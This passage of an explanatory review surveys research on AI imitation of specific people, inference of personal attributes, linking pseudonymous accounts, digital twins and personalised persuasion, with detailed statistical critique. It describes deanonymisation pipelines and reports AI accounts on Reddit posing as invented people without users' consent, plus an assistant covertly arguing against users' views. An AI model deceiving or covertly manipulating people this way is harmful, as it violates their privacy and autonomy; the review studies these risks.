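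Larger models did not have an advantage here. Though GPT-5 was far more capable than the small model, it wrote long, hedged replies that sounded like an assistant, and the researchers' automated judge scored it little better than Qwen3-8B before any training. No human judges saw GPT-5's replies. Neither this study nor the other experiments on readers discussed here included any of the leading models of late 2026.

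### Acquaintances and strangers

Strangers were much easier to fool than friends in *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build five imitations, all based on an older small model, Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 60 questions, judges ranked the volunteer's answer and the five imitations' answers by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Seven friends of at least three years ranked the real answer first more often than any imitation. Five strangers, given only a basic profile, preferred some of the imitations. The difference between the groups is statistically clear for this volunteer, but it comes from twelve judges and one person's messages.

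The best answers in that study came from combining fine-tuning with a search of old messages. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where brevity and tone matter, and searching helped most with questions about opinions and preferences.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could pass as the study's lead author in a group chat with friends who hadn't been told an AI was involved. The AI used Gemini 1.5 Pro, already an old model, and drew on a decade of private messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. A friend had up to ten minutes to decide which of two players was the real author. Friends chose the AI over the author himself in 7 of 20 games, and over a second friend pretending to be him in 7 of 10.

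With so few games, neither result differs reliably from a coin toss. The uncertainty range for 7 in 20 is about 18% to 57%, which covers both clear failure and a perfect match. People also found it hard to tell their friends apart when no AI was playing. In 30 games among groups of three friends, the judge identified the right person only 17 times, and judges who got it wrong were still 72% confident on average. The judges' difficulty came partly from the rules, which required players to discuss a set problem, such as getting a baby elephant off a skyscraper, and barred personal questions that would have revealed who was who.

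When asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it. Those who noticed something wrong mostly said the AI exaggerated the author's style. It overused his emojis, opened three messages the same way, and wrote "let's gooooo" early in the chat, although he tended to save it for the end. It also didn't push back when a friend called it incompetent.

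### From public posts to private messages

In these experiments, every imitation based on public material was either the same kind of writing as its source or meant for a public audience. The Dennett model answered philosophical questions, the Reddit model wrote Reddit comments, and the *Question Time* answers were for television. None of the experiments tested whether a fraudster with only someone's posts could pass as that person in a message to their mother.

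Wellyanto and colleagues ran into this problem while building their system. An early version that drew only on one man's WhatsApp messages, mostly to family, was polite and reserved. Another that drew only on his messages from the dating app Tinder was aggressively flirtatious. Either version would have sounded wrong to the other audience. A model that draws only on someone's public posts would probably also sound wrong to a sister or a close colleague.

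Public material may supply facts that private messages lack. Wellyanto and colleagues found that basic biographical details rarely appear in chat logs, since friends have no reason to tell each other what they both know, and the autobiography seemed to supply them. A public profile often lists such details, including schools, employers and home towns. An impersonator working from public sources might therefore get a person's history right and the tone wrong. How much the wrong tone matters would depend on the recipient. The participants in *IMPersona* who rarely texted the person had trouble spotting even imitations built from private messages, and they would have less sense of the right tone.

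### Why readers accept what software rejects

Authorship-checking software rejects most imitations that a chatbot writes from samples of a person's writing, but readers often accept them, mainly because the software and the readers check different things. The software measures small differences in how often words and patterns occur, which nobody could count while reading. Readers judge whether the message sounds like the person and whether the person might say it.

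Herbold and colleagues' readers overlooked large differences in vocabulary and repetition, well over one standard deviation on each measure. In preliminary work, the same team found that software could tell real answers from imitations with 89% accuracy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared human and machine judges on the same Reddit and chat replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually matched or beat the majority vote of about six people at finding the real reply, so the text contained clues to the writer that the human judges missed.

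Readers do pay some attention to style. When Wellyanto and colleagues interviewed players after the all-human games, most groups said they had relied on word choice, habits such as typos and emojis, and signs of personality. These features stand out, and a model can easily copy them, even to excess. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), researchers removed the slang and other informal cues from a Twitter conversation before asking a model to reply as one of the speakers. Fourteen of 15 judges then chose the genuine reply over the model's, and the other said that both fitted.

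In the study of famous authors, the more machine-like a prompted model's text scored on a commercial detector, the less often expert readers chose it. Clichés accounted for part of the effect. General readers were much less sensitive to the same signals, and fine-tuning removed most of the clues that the experts had used.

No team has yet given the same imitations to both authorship software and the imitated person's friends. Gupta and Ishihara tested product reviews only on software, and *IMPersona* tested chats only on people. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from differences in length, genre and model.

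### Warnings and short chats

Some conditions of these experiments raise the pass rate and others lower it. People who are told that they may be talking to a machine look for signs of one, which lowers the pass rate for models and real people alike. Outside experiments, people normally assume that their correspondents are who they claim to be. Wellyanto and colleagues therefore argue that an imitation that passes their test would pass more easily in everyday use.

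Their own test only partly removed the warning. The friends didn't know about the AI, but they knew that one of the two players was an impostor. The readers in Herbold and colleagues' study had less warning, since they thought that every answer came from the programme, but they still had to rate how likely the named speaker was to have given each one. None of these experiments put an imitation among someone's ordinary messages to see whether they would notice.

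Short chats have the opposite effect, because they leave a model little time to make mistakes. *IMPersona* collected about 6,500 messages in about 1,000 chats, an average of six or seven per chat, counting both sides. The games with Wellyanto and colleagues' AI averaged 43 messages. Several of the signs that friends noticed in those games, such as a repeated greeting or a phrase used too early, only show up over a longer exchange.

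Nobody has measured the size of either effect, so the 44% can't be corrected for them. A researcher could measure both by showing the same imitations to warned and unwarned friends and letting some of the chats run longer. How often people are fooled would also depend on the kind of fraud. A fake request for an urgent payment may take one or two messages to someone with no reason for suspicion, which makes it easier than the task in *IMPersona*. A fraudster who has to keep up a friendship for weeks gives the recipient many more chances to notice that something is wrong and to ask a question that only the real person could answer.

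## Experiments on predicting a person from their record

To influence someone, it would help to predict how they will react to something new, which is a different task from copying how they write. If a model could predict which of ten messages a particular person would find most convincing, a manipulator could test all ten on the model and send only that one.

Researchers have tested parts of this process, but apparently nobody has published a test of all of it on named individuals. The closest work on named people is *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), which had models vote as real members of the parliament. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports that study's result as a weighted F1 of 0.793, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false predictions. Members tend to vote with their political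 group, so a model could score well with little other information. When the researchers asked for reasoning, the models sometimes used details from a politician's life to argue plausibly for a position the politician had not taken, so a convincing explanation does not show that a prediction is right.

### Facts that posts give away

The simplest kind of prediction is attribute inference, or guessing facts such as age, place or job from what someone has written. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well nine models could infer eight attributes of 520 Reddit users from their comments. GPT-4, which is now long out of date, did best, getting 85.5% right with its first guess. It was most accurate on sex (98%) and least accurate on income (63%), with location at 86% and age at 78%. Small clues were often enough. In one invented example, the writer complained of always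 getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed them in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

The 85.5% measures agreement with human readers of the same posts, because the researchers had no independent record of who the users were. They read the profiles and labelled whatever they could work out, with the help of forum names and sometimes a search engine. They scored the models only on the labels they were at least fairly sure of, which left 1,066 labels, or about two of the eight attributes per person. The comments also came from forums likely to contain personal details. GPT-4 could find most of what a careful reader would find, at about a hundredth of the cost, but the study doesn't show that it could fill in all eight attributes for any given person.

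Removing place names and other identifying details with a commercial tool helped only partly, as GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right.

Later work has automated more of the inference. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports inferring Reddit users' attributes with 85 to 100% accuracy, depending on the category. The researchers then used the inferred attributes of the ten most identifiable users as LinkedIn search filters. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) found that even simple classifiers could detect legally protected characteristics from Reddit comments, though performance varied by forum and trait.

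Personality seems much harder to infer from people's posts than where they live. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read people's Facebook posts and estimated five standard traits, such as extraversion. The estimates correlated with people's own questionnaire scores at 0.29 to 0.33, which means they accounted for about a tenth of the variation in those scores. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) adds that accuracy in this experiment varied between demographic groups.

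### Linking anonymous accounts to people

Many people write more freely under a pseudonym than under their own name. If a model can link a person's pseudonymous account to their named one, it has a larger and perhaps more candid record to work from.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and handles, and gave the summary to a model that could search the web. The model named 226 of the users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly abstained on the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

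A second experiment ran in the other direction, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searching for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The software shortlisted 100 accounts for each person by comparing summaries. One model then chose a candidate, and another checked the match and gave a confidence level. When the researchers set the confidence threshold high enough for 99% of the software's answers to be right, it found 45.1% of the people. The shortlisting method alone found 4.4%. An adaptation of an older technique, which had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%.

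The software linked accounts much more often when people had posted more. One test split each Reddit user's film discussions into two artificial accounts. The software linked 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both halves, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The researchers accepted one wrong answer in ten.

The people tested had publicly linked their accounts, so these success rates are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the low error rate should carry over to real attacks, because a cautious attacker can always decline to guess. That holds only if the person is likely to be among the candidates. Everyone in the LinkedIn experiment had a matching account. If most people had none, more of the confident answers would be wrong.

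The researchers also tested the model on people who were actually anonymous, using partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. The model appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) examines the related risk that a model might identify someone during a harmless analysis without being asked to.

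### Digital twins from interviews

A digital twin is a model set up to answer as a particular person would, usually by putting information about that person in the prompt. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life story and views on society. The participants also filled in surveys and repeated them two weeks later. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent leading model, to predict answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire.

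| What the prediction used | Answers matched | As a share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column divides each figure by 79.5%, because people don't always agree with their own earlier answers. The study's first version reported 85% on this kind of scale, and *Identity from the Outside* (2026) warns against reading that as a raw agreement rate. Giving everybody the most common answer would score about 75% on the same scale. The fair measure of the interview's contribution is the ten-point difference between the figures before that division, 59.3% and 69.4%.

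Most of that gain remained when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, leaving roughly 1,300 words (67.1%), and when they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary that removed the person's own wording (68.7%). So these predictions depended mainly on what people had revealed and hardly at all on their wording.

The twins did no better than simple guesses when money was at stake. Participants played five games for real payments, including one that measures how far a person will trust a stranger with money, the kind of decision a fraudster would most want to forecast. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview-and-survey twins missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for assuming that everyone would make the average choice.

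### Why a twin can be accurate and still not know the person

Other twin studies report accuracy around 75% and correlations as low as 0.20. Both can be true, though they look contradictory. In an invented example, three people rate statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), and a model gives the same answers for all three.

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Cal | Every twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I enjoy seeing friends | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
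| I trust advertisements | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| I would lend a colleague money | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

A common measure of accuracy gives credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

The range here is 6 points, and the twins are off by one point in six of the nine cells and exactly right in the other three, so their average accuracy is 89%. Their answers reflect that people like their friends and distrust advertising, which is true of nearly everyone, but don't show whether Ana or Cal is more likely to lend money. The correlation across people, which measures whether the twins put individuals in the right order on each question, counts as zero because the twins never differ from one another.

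A better-informed model might predict 4, 5 and 6 for the lending question. Each prediction is one point too high, so accuracy on that question falls from 89% to 83%. But the model ranks the three people in the correct order, so a fraudster looking for the person most willing to lend would prefer it.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) measured both quantities in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a particular article or apply for a job. The participants had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves, and GPT-4.1 used those answers to imitate them.

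| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving a model 500 of a person's answers, to make a "twin" of that person, raised its accuracy by barely more than a percentage point over a model given no information about them. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's own improved more, but remained weak. The twins' answers were closer to the generic model's than to those of the people they were meant to represent. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not fix the problem, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232.

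Park and colleagues' twins distinguished people to some extent. The interview-and-survey version agreed with its own person 73% of the time and with a generic model 64%. Their high correlations for personality, up to 0.86, are compatible with Peng and colleagues' low ones. Peng and colleagues point out that the Park study computes correlation across questions within each person, so a twin can score high by reproducing the pattern most people share. In the invented example, that method would give Ana's generic twin a correlation of 0.98. In the real data, twins given only demographic details reached 0.73 on personality, although their average error was no smaller than if everyone had been assigned the sample's average scores.

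### Data that a company might already hold

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports much better results at telling people apart. The researchers used small open-weight models to build twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. Each twin was based on up to 766 of the participant's answers. One model, Qwen 3, predicted 183 other answers with 76% accuracy, compared with 65 to 66% when it had no personal information, and its correlation across people was 0.50. Across all 60 set-ups, the highest accuracy was 78.8% and the highest correlation was 0.59, achieved by two different models.

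Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German panel's questions reveal more about individuals than those Peng and colleagues used. The choice of test questions may matter just as much. Kinzinger and Hartmann held back a random fifth of the panel's ordinary questions, more than half of which concerned migration, housing or employment. A model can often deduce one such fact from others. Only about seven of the 183 concerned attitudes, values or personality, whereas Peng and colleagues asked people to react to new material. A high score on the panel is therefore better evidence that a model can fill gaps in someone's file than that it can predict how that person will respond to a message.

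Kinzinger and Hartmann conclude that a firm with about 1,000 answers per customer could build useful twins without commissioning special interviews. More answers helped, but choosing the most revealing questions was not clearly better or worse than picking them at random. They tested only survey answers, though, and a shop's purchase records may be less informative.

### Twins from posting histories

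Few attackers can get a two-hour interview with their target. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested data closer to what an outsider could collect, using an average of 15 past posts from each of 2,000 users of a Chinese microblogging site. A model received a user's past posts and a new post, and had to pick the user's real reply from four options. The other three were replies by different people to similar posts.

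Claude Sonnet 4, the best model tested and now an old one, chose the correct reply from four options 53.9% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. On a sample of 50 items, three human annotators averaged 64% and GPT-5 scored 60%. Models did worse when they had to write the reply themselves. When a judge model compared their replies with the same three wrong options, the best model's replies won 38.7% of the time.

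Even the 53.9% may overstate how well the models can predict a person. Du and colleagues began with 8,045 examples and kept those in which the real reply stood out most clearly as fitting the user's history. The models also had only to recognise the real reply among alternatives, which is easier than predicting it. Only the real reply was written for the post in question, so a model could score better by judging which reply suited the post, without learning anything about the person.

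*Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026) used Twitter data to simulate networks of real users. It reports that the simulated users reproduced how individual and collective opinions changed over time, and that the traits taken from their real accounts contributed most to this result. This is closer to forecasting reactions from a public record, but the study simulated opinions drifting within a network and did not test messages chosen to change them.

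### Trying out messages on a twin

The closest test of the manipulator's method comes from public health. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from 301 young American smokers, who each judged ten messages about quitting. A language model acting as each smoker's "digital twin" received a profile of the smoker and seven of their ratings, then predicted the other three on a five-point scale.

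The best twins matched the exact rating 45 to 49% of the time, depending on whether the question was about the content, coping with cravings or quitting. Models without the person's earlier ratings did so at most 39% of the time. When the researchers merged the scale into negative, neutral and positive, the twins were right 66 to 75% of the time, but most ratings were neutral or favourable, which made the right category easier to guess. The best twins scored about 0.24 to 0.30 on a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, where 1 is perfect.

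Han and colleagues also used the twins to select messages. Real smokers rated these messages higher than randomly chosen ones, and the ratings came within half a point of those for the best possible selection. But the researchers selected the top 5 to 25 messages overall rather than one for each smoker. The twins may therefore have succeeded by finding messages that most people liked, which an ordinary focus group could also do. The study measured ratings, not whether anybody smoked less. Its participants were anonymous members of a research panel who had supplied the data themselves.

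### What this means for advertisers and attackers

A weak forecast can be worth more to an advertiser than to someone pursuing one victim. If predictions and real reactions both follow bell curves, the chance that a twin puts a person on the correct side of the average is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation across people. At Peng and colleagues' 0.20 this comes to 56%, and at Kinzinger and Hartmann's best figure of 0.59 it is 70%. An advertiser with a million customers can profit from being right 56% of the time, because each mistake costs little. Companies may also hold records of how their customers responded to earlier messages, the kind of information that helped most in the smoking study.

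An attacker with one target and a handful of public posts has less information, and would be wrong nearly as often as right at the lower figure. Fraudsters who write to thousands of people are in much the same position as the advertiser, but they seldom have survey answers or past reactions to use. Separate experiments on persuasion test whether fitting a message to someone's traits makes it more persuasive to them.

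Attackers may not need to predict what a target will say or do. Attribute inference and account linking work considerably better on public writing than digital twins do, and they can reveal the target's employer, town or hobby. These details make a message believable, as do the profiles used in phishing trials. For example, an attacker who learns from a target's posts that the target has just moved house has a plausible reason to write.

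## Experiments on whether fitting a message to a person persuades them

A model can guess someone's age, town and politics from their posts and use the guesses to choose an argument, but this may not make the argument more persuasive. Studies of whether it does often mix three questions: how persuasive the model is compared with a human or with no message, how much the personal information adds, and where that information came from. Researchers can measure the effect of the information only by comparing the same model with and without it. In most experiments participants filled in a questionnaire, so the model received correct facts that an outsider would have had to infer from a public record.

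### Debates with and without personal data

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 short online debates with 900 participants, on propositions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, taken from a questionnaire. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

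The best-known result is that GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%. That does not mean it persuaded 81% more people. Suppose that 30 in 100 people who debate a human finish at 4 or 5 on the scale, measured towards the opponent's side. Their odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.429. Multiplying by 1.812 gives 0.777, and converting back to a probability p gives

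p = 0.777 / (1 + 0.777) ≈ 0.44

The number therefore rises from 30 to 44 in 100, whereas an 81.2% increase in people would have taken it to 54. The same conversion works for the other opponents:

| Opponent | Odds, relative to a human without data | People at 4 or 5, if a human without data gets 30 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human without data | 1 | 30 |
| Human with data | 0.843 | 27 |
| GPT-4 without data | 1.219 | 34 |
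| GPT-4 with data | 1.812 | 44 |

Only the last row differs reliably from the first. Salvi and colleagues also convert the 81.2% into a 64.4% chance (1.812 / 2.812) that GPT-4 with data would be more persuasive than a human, leaving out ties.

Both figures compare a machine that has personal data with a human who doesn't, so they mix the effect of the data with the effect of the machine. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the data. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.487, an increase in odds of 48.7%. The team originally called this difference statistically significant, but withdrew the claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected 95% range runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. In the example, GPT-4 with data might persuade slightly fewer than the 34 people it persuades without data, or as many as 54.

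The two comparisons are easy to confuse. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, cites the 81.2% figure as the advantage over a persuader without personal data, and treats the importance of personalisation as settled.

The debate format also makes the result hard to apply to ordinary messages. Participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue, except when their opponent was GPT-4 with data about them. Some of the model's advantage may therefore come from stopping people from talking themselves into their assigned position, which someone reading a message wouldn't be doing.

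### Training and facts add more than personal data

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), could measure a small effect precisely. In it, 76,977 British adults took part in conversations with 19 models about 707 political issues. They rated their opinions from 0 to 100 before and after. Persuasive conversations without personal data moved opinions by 8.5 points compared with a control group. Adding personal data moved them another 0.43 points, with a range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method of personalisation added more than one point in any of the three experiments.

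| Change | Gain in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Telling it to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 | 6.9 |

Later training can matter more than a model's size. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Across persuasion strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

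The model in this study had better personal data than a persuader who relied on public posts would usually have. In the simplest version, it read the participant's starting position on the issue under discussion and their explanation of it. Other versions used nine further details, such as age and party affiliation, in training. Few public records contain someone's reasons for opposing the specific policy that a persuader wants them to support.

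The gain may be small partly because a model given no information about somebody beforehand can still read their objections during a conversation and answer them, which is a kind of personalisation. That can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier experiment with single messages found no gain.

The two studies' results are compatible once the correction is taken into account. Salvi and colleagues' range includes both a negligible benefit and a large one, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' estimate is close to the negligible end.

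### The dispute over microtargeting

In 2024 researchers disagreed about whether models could tailor messages usefully. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write advertisements, political appeals and health messages to suit particular personalities, political leanings or moral values. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 people, the matched messages influenced attitudes and intentions significantly more than unmatched ones did.

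In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 up to nine demographic and political facts about each reader and had it write them a message about one of four policies. Targeted messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and untargeted ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Messages fitted to the wrong attributes moved opinion by 3.12 points.

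Teeny and Matz objected that the model had barely personalised the messages and that simple demographics gave it too little information to work with. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first objection. They answered the second by noting that campaigns have data such as age and party but seldom know people's psychological traits. They also denied having concluded that personalisation could never work.

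The larger 2025 study mostly settled that fitting a message to a person's demographics and stated opinions has a small positive effect, but it did not test personality. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political advertisements matched to personality were consistently but only slightly more persuasive. They estimated that matching would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000, although they extrapolated this from ratings of how persuasive an advertisement seemed. Warnings may not help much. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up alerts in three studies and found that the tailored advertisements remained more persuasive. But models infer personality from posts only weakly, so an outsider would have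 trouble matching advertisements to it.

### Newer evidence, including donations

The most relevant meta-analysis provides little evidence about personal data. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the results of seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between models and humans (0.02 standard deviations). Only one of its twelve estimates involved personalisation, and that one came from the GPT-4 debates.

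In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested personalisation with real money. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants, each person saw six charity appeals styled as social media posts and could donate any part of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the appeals and people wrote the other half. Some appeals were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were tailored to a person with different characteristics.

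In the first experiment, matched appeals raised no more than generic ones. In the second, people gave 13.7% of their bonus after matched appeals and 11.1% after generic ones, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The model's appeals were the same in both experiments. Only the participants and the human writers changed, and the writers in the second experiment wrote for people like themselves. Readers of the second experiment's appeals rated the model's matched and generic ones almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7. It is therefore unclear whether the model's tailoring produced the gain, though the researchers found no reliable difference between human and machine writers in how much matching increased donations.

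The model's mismatched appeals scored only 4.55 with readers, and wrongly targeted messages also did poorly in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment. This is a bigger problem for someone working from a public record than for a researcher with a questionnaire, because the person using the record has to guess and will sometimes be wrong. If a correct guess helps only a little and a wrong one does more harm, a generic message may be the better choice.

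### The University of Zurich trial on Reddit

Only one of the experiments discussed here gave models information inferred from people's own public posts. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders awards a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them.

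The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, assigned to posts at random. For the generic replies, models were given only the post. For the personalised replies, another model first estimated the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas before the experiment, to match the forum's style. In each case the software drafted 16 replies, used a model to judge a knockout tournament between them, and posted the winner.

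| Reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Fine-tuned on the forum's style | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The weakest part of the design is the comparison showing that the bots outperformed people, which media coverage emphasized. The researchers assigned the three kinds of AI reply at random, but human users chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. The bots answered only posts that a model could handle without recent knowledge. The team also dropped every post that its author later deleted, which cut the sample from 1,061 to 478. If people who changed their minds were more or less likely than others to delete their posts, the persuasion rates could be too high or too low.

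The randomised comparison of personalised and generic replies shows a gap of 1.2 percentage points in favour of personalised ones. If the 478 posts were split evenly, the uncertainty runs from roughly 7 points in favour of generic replies to 10 in favour of personalised ones. The trial therefore can't rule out a useful gain from reading someone's history, but it gives no good evidence of one. The abstract doesn't report how often the inferred attributes were right.

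If anything, imitating the forum's style seems to have made replies less persuasive. The fine-tuned replies earned deltas about half as often as the generic ones. But the fine-tuned replies came from a single model and the generic ones from three, so style may not be the reason for the difference.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts also posed as invented people, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers may treat an invented experience as evidence, and accept an argument from a supposed survivor that they would have disputed from a stranger. The trial didn't test the same arguments without false identities, so nobody can say how much of the 17 or 18% depended on them.

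The forum's moderators revealed the experiment, which users had not consented to, in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. Reddit announced "formal legal demands" against the researchers. The team argued that the findings would help people defend against AI manipulation, and wrote in its abstract that a researcher had reviewed every comment for harmful content before posting. The moderators feared that publication would encourage similar experiments. The Decoder reports that the bots wrote 1,783 comments, their accounts are now suspended, and the team decided not to publish. The figures above come only from the abstract, which the researchers wrote while the trial was still running.

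### When persuasion becomes manipulation

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) defines persuasion as influence that is intentional, free of coercion and usually carried by language. This definition covers both a doctor's advice and a fraudster's plea. One practical test for manipulation is whether the message would still work if the recipient knew who had sent it, what the sender wanted and which of its claims were false. An accurate argument for a policy can still work under those conditions, unlike a request for money from someone pretending to be a friend. The test misses some cases, such as an advertiser who openly exploits a compulsive gambler, but it shows that tailoring a message isn't manipulative in itself.

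By this test, most of the GPT-4 debates look like ordinary persuasion. About three in four participants who faced the model realised that it was an AI, and people who believed they were debating a machine shifted towards their opponent's position more than those who believed they were debating a person. The Reddit replies are different because the people they were presented as coming from did not exist.

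The factual claims in a persuasive message can also be false. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 claims that their models made and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. This doesn't show that falsehoods persuade better than truths, since a model that makes more claims may also make more mistakes. In *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), GPT-4o-mini debated people interactively, using both personal data and deliberately fabricated statistics, and was more persuasive than fixed human-written arguments. That result comes from 33 participants and combines the two methods, so it can't show which of them mattered.

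#### Opinions and actions

A fraudster needs the recipient to do something, not just change their opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both opinions and actions in 14,779 British adults. After a conversation of about seven minutes, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in the first study and 19.7 points more likely in the second. In the first study, they also gave about eight pence more to the organisation behind the petition.

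The set-ups that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. That is too few combinations to rule out a moderate link in either direction, but the results for supplying facts about the issue support the finding. This strategy was among the best at changing opinions and the worst of eight at getting signatures, though it still added 16 points. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes a similar split in earlier research on charity chatbots, where changing a chatbot's style affected people's trust in it but did not consistently affect donations.

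Personalisation could therefore have a larger or smaller effect on actions than the small benefit it has for opinions, and the ten-cent donations are the only direct evidence here. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues did not test personal data, but one of their exploratory results was that the conversations changed behaviour mainly among people who already supported the cause. A public record often shows what somebody supports, so it might help a manipulator more in deciding whom to ask, and for what, than in wording the request. However, signing a petition is a much smaller step than sending a large sum to a stranger, so the result may not extend to requests like that.

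#### Fading effects and missed chances

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 political study kept only 36 to 42% of the original shift in their views. This fading matters much more to a campaign, which needs the change to last until election day, than to a fraudster, who needs it to last only until the payment goes through.

A field experiment suggests that it is hard to make up for the fading by repeating a message unnoticed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant. For some of them, the assistant covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation about the policy with another group at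 the end moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

The assistant rarely had a chance to bring up the policy. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, 40% of the group never saw the policy mentioned. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations per person, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks are evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

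An impersonator would not have the assistant's difficulty in raising the subject, because someone posing as a friend can write unexpectedly about a lost wallet and the recipient will at least read the message.

### Messages from someone the recipient trusts

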